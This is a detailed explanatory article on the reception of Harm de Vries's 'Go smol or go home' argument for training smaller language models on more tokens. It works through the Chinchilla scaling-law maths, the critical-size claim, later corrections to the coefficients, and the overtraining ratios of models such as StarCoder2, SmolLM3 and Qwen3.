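# Reception and legacy of Harm de Vries's "Go smol or go home" argument

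## April 2023: what the post argued and which models it explained

In the April 2023 blog post "Go smol or go home", Harm de Vries argued that most developers should train smaller language models on more text than the standard advice recommended. Such models take somewhat more computing to train, but they are faster and cheaper to run and easier to use for people with few graphics processors. Most developers at the time took their advice from a 2022 DeepMind study known as Chinchilla, after the model its researchers built. The study recommended how to divide a fixed amount of computing between the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train it.

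De Vries worked at ServiceNow Research and co-led BigCode, an open scientific collaboration that builds language models for writing code. Much of the post grew out of discussions in BigCode's training group.

### The Chinchilla law

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) asked how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between model size and training text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, roughly 6 × N × D for a model with N parameters and D training tokens. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Developers had followed that pattern. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

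Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they used Gopher's compute budget to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, against Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the usual rule of thumb.

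The team reached its result by three methods. De Vries used the one that fits a formula to the final loss of every run. Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token, and lower is better:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, since text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from limited training text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these exponents, doubling the model's size cuts A/N^α by about 21%, and doubling the training text cuts B/D^β by about 18%. Each cut applies to a smaller remainder, so each doubling reduces the error by less than the one before.

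The three methods agree on the direction but less well on the amounts. For a model of 10 billion parameters, the estimate based on the best training runs gives an optimum of 205 billion tokens, while the fitted formula gives 410 billion. De Vries pointed out that, of the three methods, the formula favours the smallest models and the most text. A small, long-trained model therefore looks less extreme by the formula than by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

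A compute-optimal model is the one that reaches a given loss with the least training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that Chinchilla's smaller size meant it needed less compute to run, but their calculation of the optimal size counted only training compute.

### Overtrained models before the post

By April 2023 several developers had already gone past the Chinchilla ratio. The usual word for this is overtraining: training a model on more tokens than is compute-optimal for its size. (It is a different thing from overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones.)

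One such model was BigCode's own SantaCoder, released at the end of the project's first round of model building in November and December 2022 (*The BigCode Project Governance Card*, 2023). *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023), which de Vries co-wrote, describes a model of 1.1 billion parameters trained on Java, JavaScript and Python. The team trained its experimental models on 118 billion tokens and the final one on twice as many, 236 billion, or about 215 tokens per parameter. It changed little else apart from how it filtered the data. Scores on code-writing tests rose strongly in all three languages, and the curves suggested to the team that training even longer would help further. SantaCoder generally beat InCoder, an open model six times its size.

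Meta's LLaMA models followed in February 2023, and their developers stated the economic reason explicitly. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) objected that the Chinchilla calculation leaves out inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests. They wrote that a large model may be cheaper to train to a given standard, but a smaller one trained for longer ends up cheaper to serve. The Chinchilla advice was to train a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, but they found that their own 7B model was still improving after a trillion.

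The smaller the LLaMA model, the further it departed from Chinchilla's ratio of training tokens to parameters. The smallest, with 6.7 billion parameters, was trained on a trillion tokens, or about 149 per parameter. The 13B model had 77 tokens per parameter and the 33B model had 43. The largest, with 65 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 21 per parameter, which is Chinchilla's ratio.

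Soon after LLaMA's release Finbarr Timbers, a former DeepMind employee who had not worked on its language models, published a blog post with much the same thesis as de Vries's. Timbers called LLaMA "Facebook's new language model" and credited tweets from late February 2023 as the inspiration. The argument was about total cost of ownership. Taking $5 million as the cost of training GPT-3 and OpenAI's price of $8 per million tokens as the cost of serving it, Timbers reckoned that serving would overtake training after 625 billion tokens. At 300 tokens an answer and 100 million answers a day, Timbers put that point 200 days away. The division is out by a factor of ten, and the true figure on those assumptions is about 21 days, which helps the argument. (A price is not a cost, though, and using one for the other pushes the opposite way.)

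Timbers's other piece of evidence is weaker. Timbers noted from Meta's published training curves that the 65B model reached a loss of 1.7 after 600 billion tokens and the 33B model after 800 billion, so a model half the size seemed to need only a third more text. But the 65B model had by then trained on only nine tokens per parameter, far short of its optimum. Going from 65B to 33B at that loss is therefore a move towards the Chinchilla ratio, not beyond it, so the comparison doesn't show how much extra text overtraining requires.

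A commenter on Timbers's LessWrong post, *Large language models aren't trained enough*, made a more basic objection. A developer who cares about inference wants the best model that fits on the available hardware, and may get it by training a large model and then compressing it. If the large model starts with 10% lower loss and compression raises its loss by 1 or 2%, it still outperforms the overtrained small model. Neither Timbers nor de Vries compared the two approaches with numbers.

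De Vries did not mention Timbers, and he acknowledged from the start that many practitioners already trained past the Chinchilla point. The post added a way to calculate how much smaller a model can get while keeping the same loss, and how much extra compute that takes.

### The price of a smaller model

Suppose a compute-optimal model has N parameters and is trained on D tokens. A smaller model with k_N × N parameters needs k_D × D tokens to reach the same loss, where k_N is the size fraction (say, one half) and k_D is the token multiple. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the smaller model takes k_N × k_D times as much compute to train, and the compute overhead is k_N × k_D − 1. Calculating the overhead for a given k_N therefore requires finding k_D.

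The first step uses the fact that the starting model is optimal. With compute fixed, a model 1% larger must make do with about 1% fewer tokens. The size term A/N^α then shrinks by about α percent of itself, and the data term B/D^β grows by about β percent of itself. At the optimum the gain and the loss cancel, or else shifting the balance would still help:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Next comes the condition that the loss stays the same. E appears on both sides and drops out, leaving

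A/(k_N N)^α + B/(k_D D)^β = A/N^α + B/D^β

Collecting the size terms on the left and the data terms on the right gives

(A/N^α) × (k_N^(−α) − 1) = (B/D^β) × (1 − k_D^(−β))

In words, the error added by shrinking the model has to equal the error removed by training it longer. The optimum condition fixes the ratio of the two bracketed terms at the front: A/N^α divided by B/D^β is always β/α. Putting that in and solving for k_D gives

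k_D = [1 − (β/α)(k_N^(−α) − 1)]^(−1/β)

N, D and the compute budget have all disappeared. Halving the optimal size costs the same percentage whether the budget is a university's or Meta's, which is why de Vries could draw one curve for every model. (De Vries noted that Kaplan and colleagues had published a similar plot in their original scaling-law paper.)

De Vries suspected that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded their published exponents, so he adjusted them slightly to match their tables; α ≈ 0.336 and β ≈ 0.283 reproduce the results. Halving the model size (k_N = 0.5) makes k_N^(−α) equal to 1.262, so the size term grows by 26.2%. To keep the loss unchanged, the data term has to shrink by the same amount. It is the larger term at the optimum, so its percentage drop is smaller, 0.262 × 0.842, or 22.1%. That leaves it at 0.779 of its old value, which takes 0.779^(−1/0.283) = 2.42 times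 the tokens. Training compute is then 0.5 × 2.42 = 1.21 times the original, an overhead of about 21%, which the post gives as 20%.

| Size fraction (k_N) | Token multiple (k_D) | Overhead from the formula | Overhead in the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.37 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 2.42 | 21% | 20% |
| 40% | 3.59 | 44% | 42% |
| 30% | 6.85 | 106% | about 100% |
| 25% | 11.6 | 189% | 188% |
| 20% | 26.4 | 430% | not given |
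| 15% | 136 | about 1,900% | not given |

As the top of the table shows, a developer can make the model a quarter smaller with little extra training compute, because small departures from the optimum make little difference. Each request then takes a quarter less computing, since running the model takes roughly 2 × N operations per token. De Vries argued that a developer who never runs the model should stay with the Chinchilla-optimal size, one who runs it occasionally should go slightly smaller, and one who runs it indefinitely should use the smallest model possible. The post gives no formula for the cases in between.

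De Vries also adapted the Chinchilla team's table of optimal models to smaller models. With 10^23 FLOP of training compute, the optimal model has 18.7 billion parameters and trains on 0.89 trillion tokens. A model 30% of that size, with 5.6 billion parameters, can reach the same loss with 6.1 trillion tokens. This raises the ratio from 48 to nearly 1,100 tokens per parameter and doubles the training compute to about 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

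Any errors in the coefficients carry over to these percentages. In *Chinchilla scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later found problems with the published coefficients. With their correction, the overhead for a half-size model is 26%, according to the blog Educating Silicon.

### The critical model size

The post's boldest claim is that shrinking a model below its "critical model size" is "near-impossible". De Vries defined this size as the minimum capacity a model needs to reach a particular loss, and estimated it at around 30% of the compute-optimal size. A few lines later, De Vries softened the claim, describing the critical size as a region of diminishing returns rather than a hard threshold and suggesting that those who do not need the smallest possible model could stay between 40% and 60% of the optimal size.

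The two versions make different claims, and the formula supports only the weaker one. The curve has no sharp change at 30%, which is roughly where the overhead reaches 100%, meaning that training takes twice as much compute as it would at the optimum. Whether that is too much depends on how heavily people will use the model, and it may be worthwhile for a widely used product.

The formula does have a true minimum, and it lies much lower. As the number of tokens grows without limit, the data term shrinks towards zero and only the size term is left. The smallest model that can still reach the target is the one whose size term alone uses up all the error that the optimal model had divided between the two terms. In the equation for k_D, this happens when the expression in square brackets reaches zero and k_D becomes infinite:

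k_N = (1 + α/β)^(−1/α)

With de Vries's exponents this is 0.097, or about 10% of the compute-optimal size. "Minimum capacity" is a fair description of that point. Between 30% and 10%, the formula allows a model to reach the same loss, but the training compute it needs rises steeply, to about five times the optimal amount at 20% of the size and about twenty times at 15%. A model at exactly 10% would need some two million times the tokens, so nobody would train one close to that limit. Still, a reader who took 30% as the minimum would rule out smaller sizes that the law allows.

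A given model can still usefully train after it reaches the critical size, which is easy to misread as a limit on training length. The size fraction compares a model with the optimal model *of the same loss*. If a developer keeps training a 6.7-billion-parameter model, its loss keeps falling, the optimal model that matches it gets larger, and the size fraction falls. On de Vries's figures, the model would reach 30% after about 7.5 trillion tokens, or 1,100 per parameter, and it would still be improving, though slowly. Developers later trained models well past that ratio.

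### LLaMA-7B and SantaCoder on the curve

De Vries then applied the analysis to the two existing models. For LLaMA-7B, the post uses 6.9 billion parameters (Meta's paper lists 6.7 billion) and a trillion tokens, which gives a training compute of 4.14 × 10^22 FLOP. The optimal model for that budget would have about 12.5 billion parameters and train on about 550 billion tokens. De Vries tried different fractions of that model size and found that 57% gave about 7.1 billion parameters and 1.09 trillion tokens, close to the real model, with a compute overhead of roughly 12%.

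SantaCoder was harder to fit. Its budget of 1.56 × 10^21 FLOP corresponds to an optimal model of 2.79 billion parameters trained on 93 billion tokens. The nearest match, at 46% of that size, was a model of 1.29 billion parameters trained on 258 billion tokens. Both numbers are too high because de Vries started from the optimal model for SantaCoder's own budget and then added the overhead, so the matched model takes about 28% more compute to train than SantaCoder did. Matching on loss directly avoids this problem but gives similar results. SantaCoder comes out at about 45% of optimal size with an overhead near 31%, and LLaMA-7B, with Meta's parameter count, stays at 57% and 12%.

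SantaCoder's placement is also less reliable because the coefficients come from DeepMind's mostly English text, and de Vries warned that they depend on the data. SantaCoder was trained on at most 268 gigabytes of code, so its 236 billion training tokens probably covered the same files more than twice. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to runs that never finished a single pass through the data.

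From these positions de Vries concluded that both models could have traded more compute for a smaller size, and that there was "ample room" to train small models for longer. For LLaMA-7B, this conclusion holds even on a pessimistic reading, because Touvron and colleagues saw the model still improving when they stopped training. BigCode's next model, StarCoder, used little of this room. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card*, the project spent January to April 2023 training the 15.5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. That is about 65 tokens per parameter, an overhead of less than 1% on de Vries's curve.

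### The limitations de Vries listed

De Vries named three weaknesses, one of which was the scaling law itself. Its predictions shift with small changes in the coefficients, and Hoffmann and colleagues had not fitted it to small models with very long training. Their fitted runs stopped at 500 billion tokens, while the 30% model for 10^23 FLOP needs twelve times that. The 2.8% figure for a slightly smaller model is therefore much more reliable than the post's claims about the critical size, where the curve is steepest and there are no data.

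The post also assumed that models with equal loss have equal ability. Two models may predict text equally well on average and still differ in what they can do, for instance in following an instruction without examples. The derivation holds loss constant, so it cannot reveal such differences, and a developer who cares about a particular skill would have to test for it.

Lastly, De Vries thought that training a small model for a long time might be harder to spread efficiently over a large computing cluster, in which case the overhead in FLOP would understate the overhead in time and money.

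## 2023 to 2024: adding inference costs and testing the critical size

De Vries calculated how much compute a smaller model takes to train, but not how much it saves in use. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of the research group Epoch AI made a first estimate later in 2023, in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces its results. Villalobos and Atkinson compared several ways to shift compute between training and inference, including overtraining, pruning (deleting parameters from a finished model) and sampling many answers to one question. Overtraining could cut the compute for each request by up to a factor of five, using up to sixteen times as much training compute. They counted a trade as efficient if saving another 1% of inference compute took less than 6% more training compute. A fifth of the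 compute per request means a fifth of the parameters, so their range extends well below the 30% that de Vries called the critical size.

Epoch AI also derived a rule for how far to go. Suppose that making a model 1% smaller, at the same loss, takes m% more training compute. The same step saves 1% of the inference compute. Shrinking the model pays as long as m times the training compute is less than the inference compute, and the cheapest size is the one where the two are equal. In the Chinchilla formula,

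m = k_N^(−α) × k_D^β − 1

Let m be the ratio of inference to training compute at which a model size minimizes total compute for a given loss. With de Vries's exponents, m is zero at the compute-optimal size, 0.6 at half that size, 1.6 at 30% and 3.3 at 20%. The "critical" size, 30% of the compute-optimal one, therefore minimizes total compute for a developer who expects to use 1.6 times as much compute for inference as for training.

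### Minimising the lifetime cost

Nikhil Sardana and Jonathan Frankle of Databricks MosaicML, which trains language models for businesses, built inference into the scaling law in a workshop paper of December 2023. The full version came out at a conference the next summer. There, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the Chinchilla question round. Hoffmann and colleagues had fixed the compute and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana and colleagues fixed the loss and looked for the model with the lowest lifetime compute:

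minimise 6 × N × D_train + 2 × N × D_inference, with L(N, D_train) held constant

D_inference is the number of tokens the model will process for its users, including both prompts and answers. The team proved that no general formula gives the best N and D_train, so they solved for them numerically.

With little inference demand, the best model size is close to Chinchilla's. For the quality of a compute-optimal 7B model and 100 billion tokens of expected use, a 6B model trained on 18% more text minimizes total compute. For the quality of a 30B model and 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6B model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which lowers total compute by 28%. Training takes about 29% more compute, while inference takes 55% less. At that quality, de Vries's critical size, 30% of the compute-optimal size, would become the best choice at roughly 50 trillion tokens of use.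 Epoch AI noted that Sam Altman had said OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 50 trillion tokens would take about 17 months.

The number of operations is a poor guide to cost, however. A processor typically reaches 40 to 60% of its peak speed in training, but can fall to about 1% when a model writes an answer, because the model produces tokens one at a time and the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory. Sardana and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation in dollars, assuming 50% utilisation for training and for reading prompts, 1% for writing answers, and typical processor rental prices. Sardana, Portes and Doubov point out in *How Long Should You Train Your Language Model?* that this can change the advice completely. For 2 trillion tokens of use, a compute-optimal 70B model needs only about 1% more lifetime compute than the best alternative,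 but costs 36% more than the cheapest one.

The cheapest models are often very small. To match a 30B model over 17.5 billion requests (about 5 trillion tokens), the cheapest option in the calculation is an 8.6B model trained on 12.1 trillion tokens, which cuts the cost from $10.8 million to $4.5 million. This model is 29% of the compute-optimal size, just below de Vries's critical size, and is trained on 1,400 tokens per parameter.

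These savings depend on whether a developer can forecast demand before training and whether users send more requests to a smaller, faster model. They also depend on the Chinchilla formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted almost entirely to runs of at most about 100 tokens per parameter.

### The test with 47 models

The workshop version included no training runs. For the full paper, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, from 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on web text and code without repeating any data. They covered ratios from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, but only the 150M model went beyond 1,000, with runs at 5,000 and 10,000. The highest ratio was 1,000 for the 370M model and 500 for the 2.5B model, and they trained the 6B model only once, at 20.

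Loss kept falling in every series. Each further reduction took far more text than the last, but the curve for the 150M model had not levelled off at 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss fell with extra compute at nearly the same rate for all ratios between 20 and 500. Sardana and colleagues found "no evidence to support the critical size hypothesis", but acknowledged that behaviour might change beyond 10,000.

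"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" rejects a stronger hypothesis than the one in de Vries's post. The paper attributes to him the claim that a model below about 30% of the optimal size cannot match the optimal model, however many tokens it is trained on. The post predicts only diminishing returns, which is what the experiment found.

The missing plateau also doesn't rule out the stronger claim, because a loss can keep falling forever without reaching a given level. In the Chinchilla formula, the loss of a model of fixed size cannot fall below E + A/N^α. With the corrected coefficients later published by Besiroglu and colleagues, the 150M model would still be about 0.07 above that limit at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and doubling its text again would lower the loss by about 0.016. The formula therefore predicts the steadily falling curve that the team observed, even though it sets a minimum loss.

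Comparing the levels of two curves would be a better test than looking for a flat stretch in one. With either the original or the corrected coefficients, the 150M model trained at 10,000 tokens per parameter should match a compute-optimal model of 0.8 to 0.9 billion parameters, which makes it 17 to 20% of optimal size. It should therefore do at least as well as the team's 750M model trained at 20 tokens per parameter. If it did, that would be direct evidence against a barrier at 30%. Sardana and colleagues do write that very small models can match larger ones trained the Chinchilla way, but they base their case against the critical size on the slope of the curves. There is also little evidence in the range that matters most, since by the same calculation only four of the 47 runs fall below 30% of optimal size: the 150M model at 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the 370M model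 at 1,000.

The experiment also bears on de Vries's worry that models with equal loss might differ in ability. Average scores on a large set of benchmarks followed loss closely. But the smaller models did little better than guessing on many individual tasks, and nearly all the models scored close to zero in some categories, such as symbolic problem solving. The average is therefore a poor measure of the skills that are hardest for small models.

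### Predicting the loss of overtrained models

In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, first released in 2024, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) tested whether experiments that use little compute can predict the result of a long training run. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text, using between 5 and 640 tokens per parameter.

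When the team held the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed and increased compute, the reducible part of the loss (everything above E) fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes. A higher ratio raised the line but left its slope about the same. The Chinchilla formula implies this pattern, which makes it possible to estimate all the lines from a few small runs. The team used five runs, four at 20 tokens per parameter and one, with an 11M model, at 320. From these they predicted the loss of a 1.4B model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%, using one three-hundredth of that model's training compute.

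By the Chinchilla coefficients, that 1.4B model is around 30% of the optimal size, which puts it in the range where de Vries had warned that there were no data. The formula did not break down there, but the error is larger than it looks because loss falls so slowly at this end of the curve. By the same coefficients, 0.7% of the loss is at least half of what the model would gain from twice as much text. A developer can use a forecast this close to estimate a model's loss, but the number of tokens a smaller model needs to match a larger one remains very uncertain.

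Gadre and colleagues also predicted the 1.4B model's average error over 17 benchmarks to within 3.6%. Individual benchmarks were much harder to predict. For a 6.9B model trained near the optimum, those predictions were off by 2% to 82%, depending on the task and the training text.

### The corrected coefficients

De Vries had suspected that Hoffmann and colleagues rounded their exponents. Besiroglu and colleagues confirmed this by finding more precise values in comments in the source file of Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, where β is 0.2849 instead of the printed 0.28. At 100 billion tokens, that difference alone changes the data term by about 13%.

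The original fit had another fault besides rounding. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart, using each point's position and colour, and fitted the formula again. Their coefficients matched the points better than even the unrounded originals did. One of Chinchilla's lead authors then explained that the fitting program had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller numbers made it stop too early. The early stop also explained the original paper's extremely narrow error margins, which would have required some 600,000 training runs.

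The new exponents are α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, each with a standard error of about 0.02. They imply an optimum near 20 tokens per parameter, in line with Chinchilla itself and with the other two methods in the original paper. The faulty fit had implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) has since strengthened the case for the lower ratio. It found that the published parameter counts differ from a standard calculation by up to 15%, but that the optimum stays near 20 with either set of counts.

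The correction matters for de Vries's argument because it raises the training compute that very small models need. Educating Silicon found that the compute overhead rises slightly, to 26%, at half the optimal size, but goes from about 100% to 166% at 30% of the optimal size and more than triples at 20%. The blog's figures match exponents rounded to 0.35 and 0.37. The rounding makes little difference at 30%, where the unrounded exponents give 161%, but a large difference at smaller sizes. At 15% of the optimal size, the blog's figure for training compute is almost 600,000 times the optimum, while the unrounded exponents give about 10,000 times.

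The corrected formula also changes the estimate for LLaMA-7B. Using de Vries's figure of 6.9 billion parameters, it puts the model at about 44% of optimal size with a compute overhead of 41%, compared with 57% and 12% in the post. So the smaller size required considerably more extra compute than de Vries thought, and Meta had less room to shrink the model further before the overhead rose steeply.

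The correction does not weaken the economic case. Besiroglu and colleagues pointed out that Villalobos and Atkinson had relied on the faulty fit. Sardana and Frankle had too, and the full version of their paper kept the Chinchilla coefficients and took its adjusted exponents from de Vries. Repeating that paper's main example with the corrected coefficients raises the saving from 28% to about 43%, with a best replacement model of about 11.6 billion parameters. The saving grows because a compute-optimal 30B model now needs only about 580 billion training tokens instead of 1.56 trillion, so its 10 trillion tokens of use make up more of the lifetime total.

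### Where the floor lies

The strong version of the critical-size claim depends on the formula's true minimum size, or floor. Only the two exponents determine the floor, so it differs between published fits. The table compares four fits. "Original" uses de Vries's exponents, and "corrected" uses Educating Silicon's overheads. "All runs" is Sardana and colleagues' fit to their 47 models (α = 0.18, β = 0.24). "Code" is the fit in *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) to 117 models trained on program code (α = 0.4853, β = 0.2983). The floors, and the overheads outside the corrected column, are calculations from these rounded exponents.

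| Size fraction | Original | Corrected | All runs | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21% | 26% | 13% | 29% |
| 40% | 44% | 59% | 25% | 65% |
| 30% | 106% | 166% | 52% | 183% |
| 20% | 430% | 1,443% | 138% | 1,465% |
| Floor (smallest possible size) | 10% | 15% | 4% | 14% |

All four floors lie well below 30%, so none of these fits supports the claim that a model at 29% of the optimal size cannot catch up. Under the corrected and code fits, however, a model at 20% of the optimal size would need so much compute that few developers would choose it. Sampling error affects the floor less than the choice of data does. Moving either corrected exponent by one standard error leaves the floor between about 13% and 16%.

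The 4% figure is the least reliable. Sardana and colleagues fitted the formula four times, adding longer runs each time, and the exponents shifted with every extension but one. Fitting only the runs of up to 100 tokens per parameter gives a floor of about 0.2%, while fitting all the runs gives 4%. No version fitted the long runs of the 150M model well, which they took as a sign that the formula is too rigid to describe both very small and larger models. The coefficients from all the runs also imply that about 7 tokens per parameter is optimal for a 1B model, but the same experiments showed that training below 20 wastes compute.

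The all-runs column has the lowest overheads in the table, even though they stress how slowly long runs improve. The overhead of shrinking a model depends on the balance between the return to extra text and the return to extra parameters, and their coefficients give a low return to both. Their finding that a law fitted only to short runs overestimates the benefit of extra text is therefore not in itself an argument against small models.

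De Vries had placed SantaCoder at 46% of optimal size, using coefficients for mostly English text. *Scaling Laws for Code* found that code needs far more tokens per parameter. By its coefficients, SantaCoder, which was trained on 215 tokens per parameter, was about 84% of the optimal size, with an overhead of 1%. This estimate is rough because SantaCoder's training data differed from the paper's and the model saw some of it more than once. Still, it suggests that a model that looks heavily overtrained by the Chinchilla rule can be close to optimal for its own kind of data.

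### Whether the fits extrapolate

Since 2025 several groups have examined when a law fitted at some ratios of tokens to parameters holds at others. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that if every training run has the same ratio, model size and the amount of training text always grow together. When α and β are also close, researchers cannot tell from the data which of the two lowered the loss. Many different pairs of coefficients then fit the runs equally well but give different predictions at all other ratios, including those that make up de Vries's curve.

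Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 small models to measure the effect. Laws fitted to a full grid of model sizes and text lengths predicted unseen runs better than laws fitted to a set of fixed ratios in 97.3% of comparisons. On Wikipedia text, the estimated optimal model size grew with the 0.36th power of compute under one design and the 0.68th under the other. These models had only 5 to 77 million parameters, and most of the ratios were below 8. On published runs of larger models, the grids had no clear general advantage.

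By this standard, the original Chinchilla runs and the wide sweep by Sardana and colleagues were both varied enough. The problem with the coefficients fitted to that sweep must therefore lie elsewhere, most likely in the formula. Kricheli and colleagues' theory assumes that the formula is correct, and a wider range of runs cannot correct a formula with the wrong shape.

The evidence about the shape is mixed. *Sub-Scaling Laws* (2025) describes cases where improvement slows more than a standard law predicts as models or datasets grow. But *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) fitted laws that include repeated sampling to 85 ordinary checkpoints and found that they also held for newly trained, heavily overtrained ones.

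The most developed alternative is Farseer, a law that *Predictable Scale* (2025) introduced and found to extrapolate better than Chinchilla's. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that it has nine coefficients. Its exponents change with model size. On the 117 code models, its average error was 0.82%, against 1.03% for the Chinchilla formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* notes that Farseer, unlike Chinchilla's law, has no irreducible loss, so the loss of a large enough model trained on enough text could in principle approach zero.

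In the Farseer equation for code, a model of fixed size still has a lowest loss that extra text cannot beat, and only adding parameters brings it down. But de Vries's single curve no longer applies to every compute budget. The budget cancelled out of his derivation because α and β were constants. If they vary with model size, halving a 70B model and halving a 1B model no longer require the same percentage of extra compute, and a developer would need to work out the overhead separately for each scale.

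## 2023 to 2026: from StarCoder2 to thousands of tokens per parameter

While researchers were testing the formula, developers kept lengthening their training runs. One of them, BigCode, cited de Vries's post as a reason for doing so.

### StarCoder2 and "Harm's law"

BigCode had trained the first StarCoder close to the compute-optimal ratio. In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) trained its successors, code models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, on 3.3 to 4.3 trillion tokens each. They wrote that they had gone far beyond the Chinchilla optimum, and cited de Vries's post for this under the name "Harm's law". De Vries was one of the paper's two corresponding authors. The 3B model was trained on at least 1,100 tokens per parameter, which puts it at 27 to 29% of the optimal size on his curve, just below the critical size.

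StarCoder2-3B matched or beat StarCoderBase-15B, a previous-generation model with five times as many parameters, and StarCoder2-15B matched or beat CodeLlama-34B. These results look like what de Vries had promised, but longer training can't fully explain them. According to his curve, the 3B model should have needed more training compute than StarCoderBase to match it. Even at 4.3 trillion tokens, training it would have taken about 7.7 × 10^22 FLOP, compared with about 9.3 × 10^22 for StarCoderBase.

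Better data probably made up much of the difference. The new training set had more than 900 billion unique tokens, four times as many as the first, and BigCode had added pull requests, notebooks and documentation. The team made at most five passes over the data. Training for nearly as long on the old set would have required far more repetition. Because the data and the training length changed together, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

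StarCoder2-7B beat CodeLlama-7B but fell behind DeepSeekCoder-6.7B. Lozhkov and colleagues wrote that they did not know why it was weaker for its size than the other two StarCoder2 models.

### Who cited the post

Hugging Face, which runs BigCode together with ServiceNow, applied the argument to its own small models. In *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7B model on 11 trillion tokens, citing de Vries for the view that better performance and cheaper inference justify long training. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide based on the training of the 3B model SmolLM3, cites him and Sardana and colleagues for the same point. It also attributes StarCoder2 partly to "learning we could have trained longer".

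The playbook also repeats the critical-size idea and conflates the post's strong and weak versions. SmolLM3, trained on 11 trillion tokens, is well below the 30% mark. By calculation, it is about 22% of the optimal size with either the original or the corrected coefficients.

Hugging Face chose 3 billion parameters for SmolLM3 because it considered that size large enough for reasoning and tool use and small enough to run locally. It did not use the curve to make that choice. It then trained the model for as long as its hardware allowed, which was roughly a month on 384 processors. De Vries had asked how small a model could be for a given loss, whereas the SmolLM3 team fixed the size first and then sought the lowest loss it could reach with that hardware.

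All these citations come from de Vries's own circle. Eight of the nine people thanked in the post co-wrote the StarCoder2 paper, and three of them, Loubna Ben Allal, Leandro von Werra and Thomas Wolf, also co-wrote *SmolLM2*. Von Werra suggested the post's title, "Go smol or go home".

Outside BigCode and Hugging Face, Sardana and colleagues tested the post's critical-size claim, and the blog Educating Silicon called the post "a nice guide" and recalculated its curve. Neither describes a developer who trained a model for longer because of the post, so its documented influence on training runs is limited to those two groups. Meta had begun overtraining before the post appeared.

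### How far developers went

The table lists dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Each ratio is the developer's stated token count divided by the stated parameter count.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7B | 2T | 286 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8B | 15T | 1,875 |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | 3B | 11T | 3,700 |
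| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4B | 36T | 9,000 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 0.6B | 36T | 60,000 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2026 | 2.69B | 34T | 12,600 |
| LFM2.5-350M | 2026 | 0.35B | 28T | 80,000 |

Meta increased its training data from 2 trillion to 15 trillion tokens in nine months, while the size of its smallest model changed little. Its 70B model went from 29 tokens per parameter to 214, according to Epoch AI's data. The two LFM2.5 models come from Liquid AI, which builds models for phones and other small devices. Liquid AI announced in *LFM2.5-350M* (2026) that it had extended the training of an existing model from 10 trillion to 28 trillion tokens. The resulting model has about 4,000 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters.

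Alibaba says that all the Qwen3 models trained on a dataset of 36 trillion tokens. This implies that the 0.6B model trained on all of it, but the Qwen3 figures need some caution because Alibaba gives no separate count for each size. Other developers vary the amount by size, as Google did when it trained the 27B version of Gemma 3 on 14 trillion tokens and the 1B version on 2 trillion. Mistral 7B, another influential small model of 2023, is missing from the table because, as Lozhkov and colleagues note, its developer released the weights without disclosing the training data.

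Tokens per parameter are easy to confuse with multiples of the Chinchilla ratio. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* puts Llama 2 7B at about 290 times the recommended ratio, but the model was trained on roughly 290 tokens per parameter, which is about 14 times the ratio.

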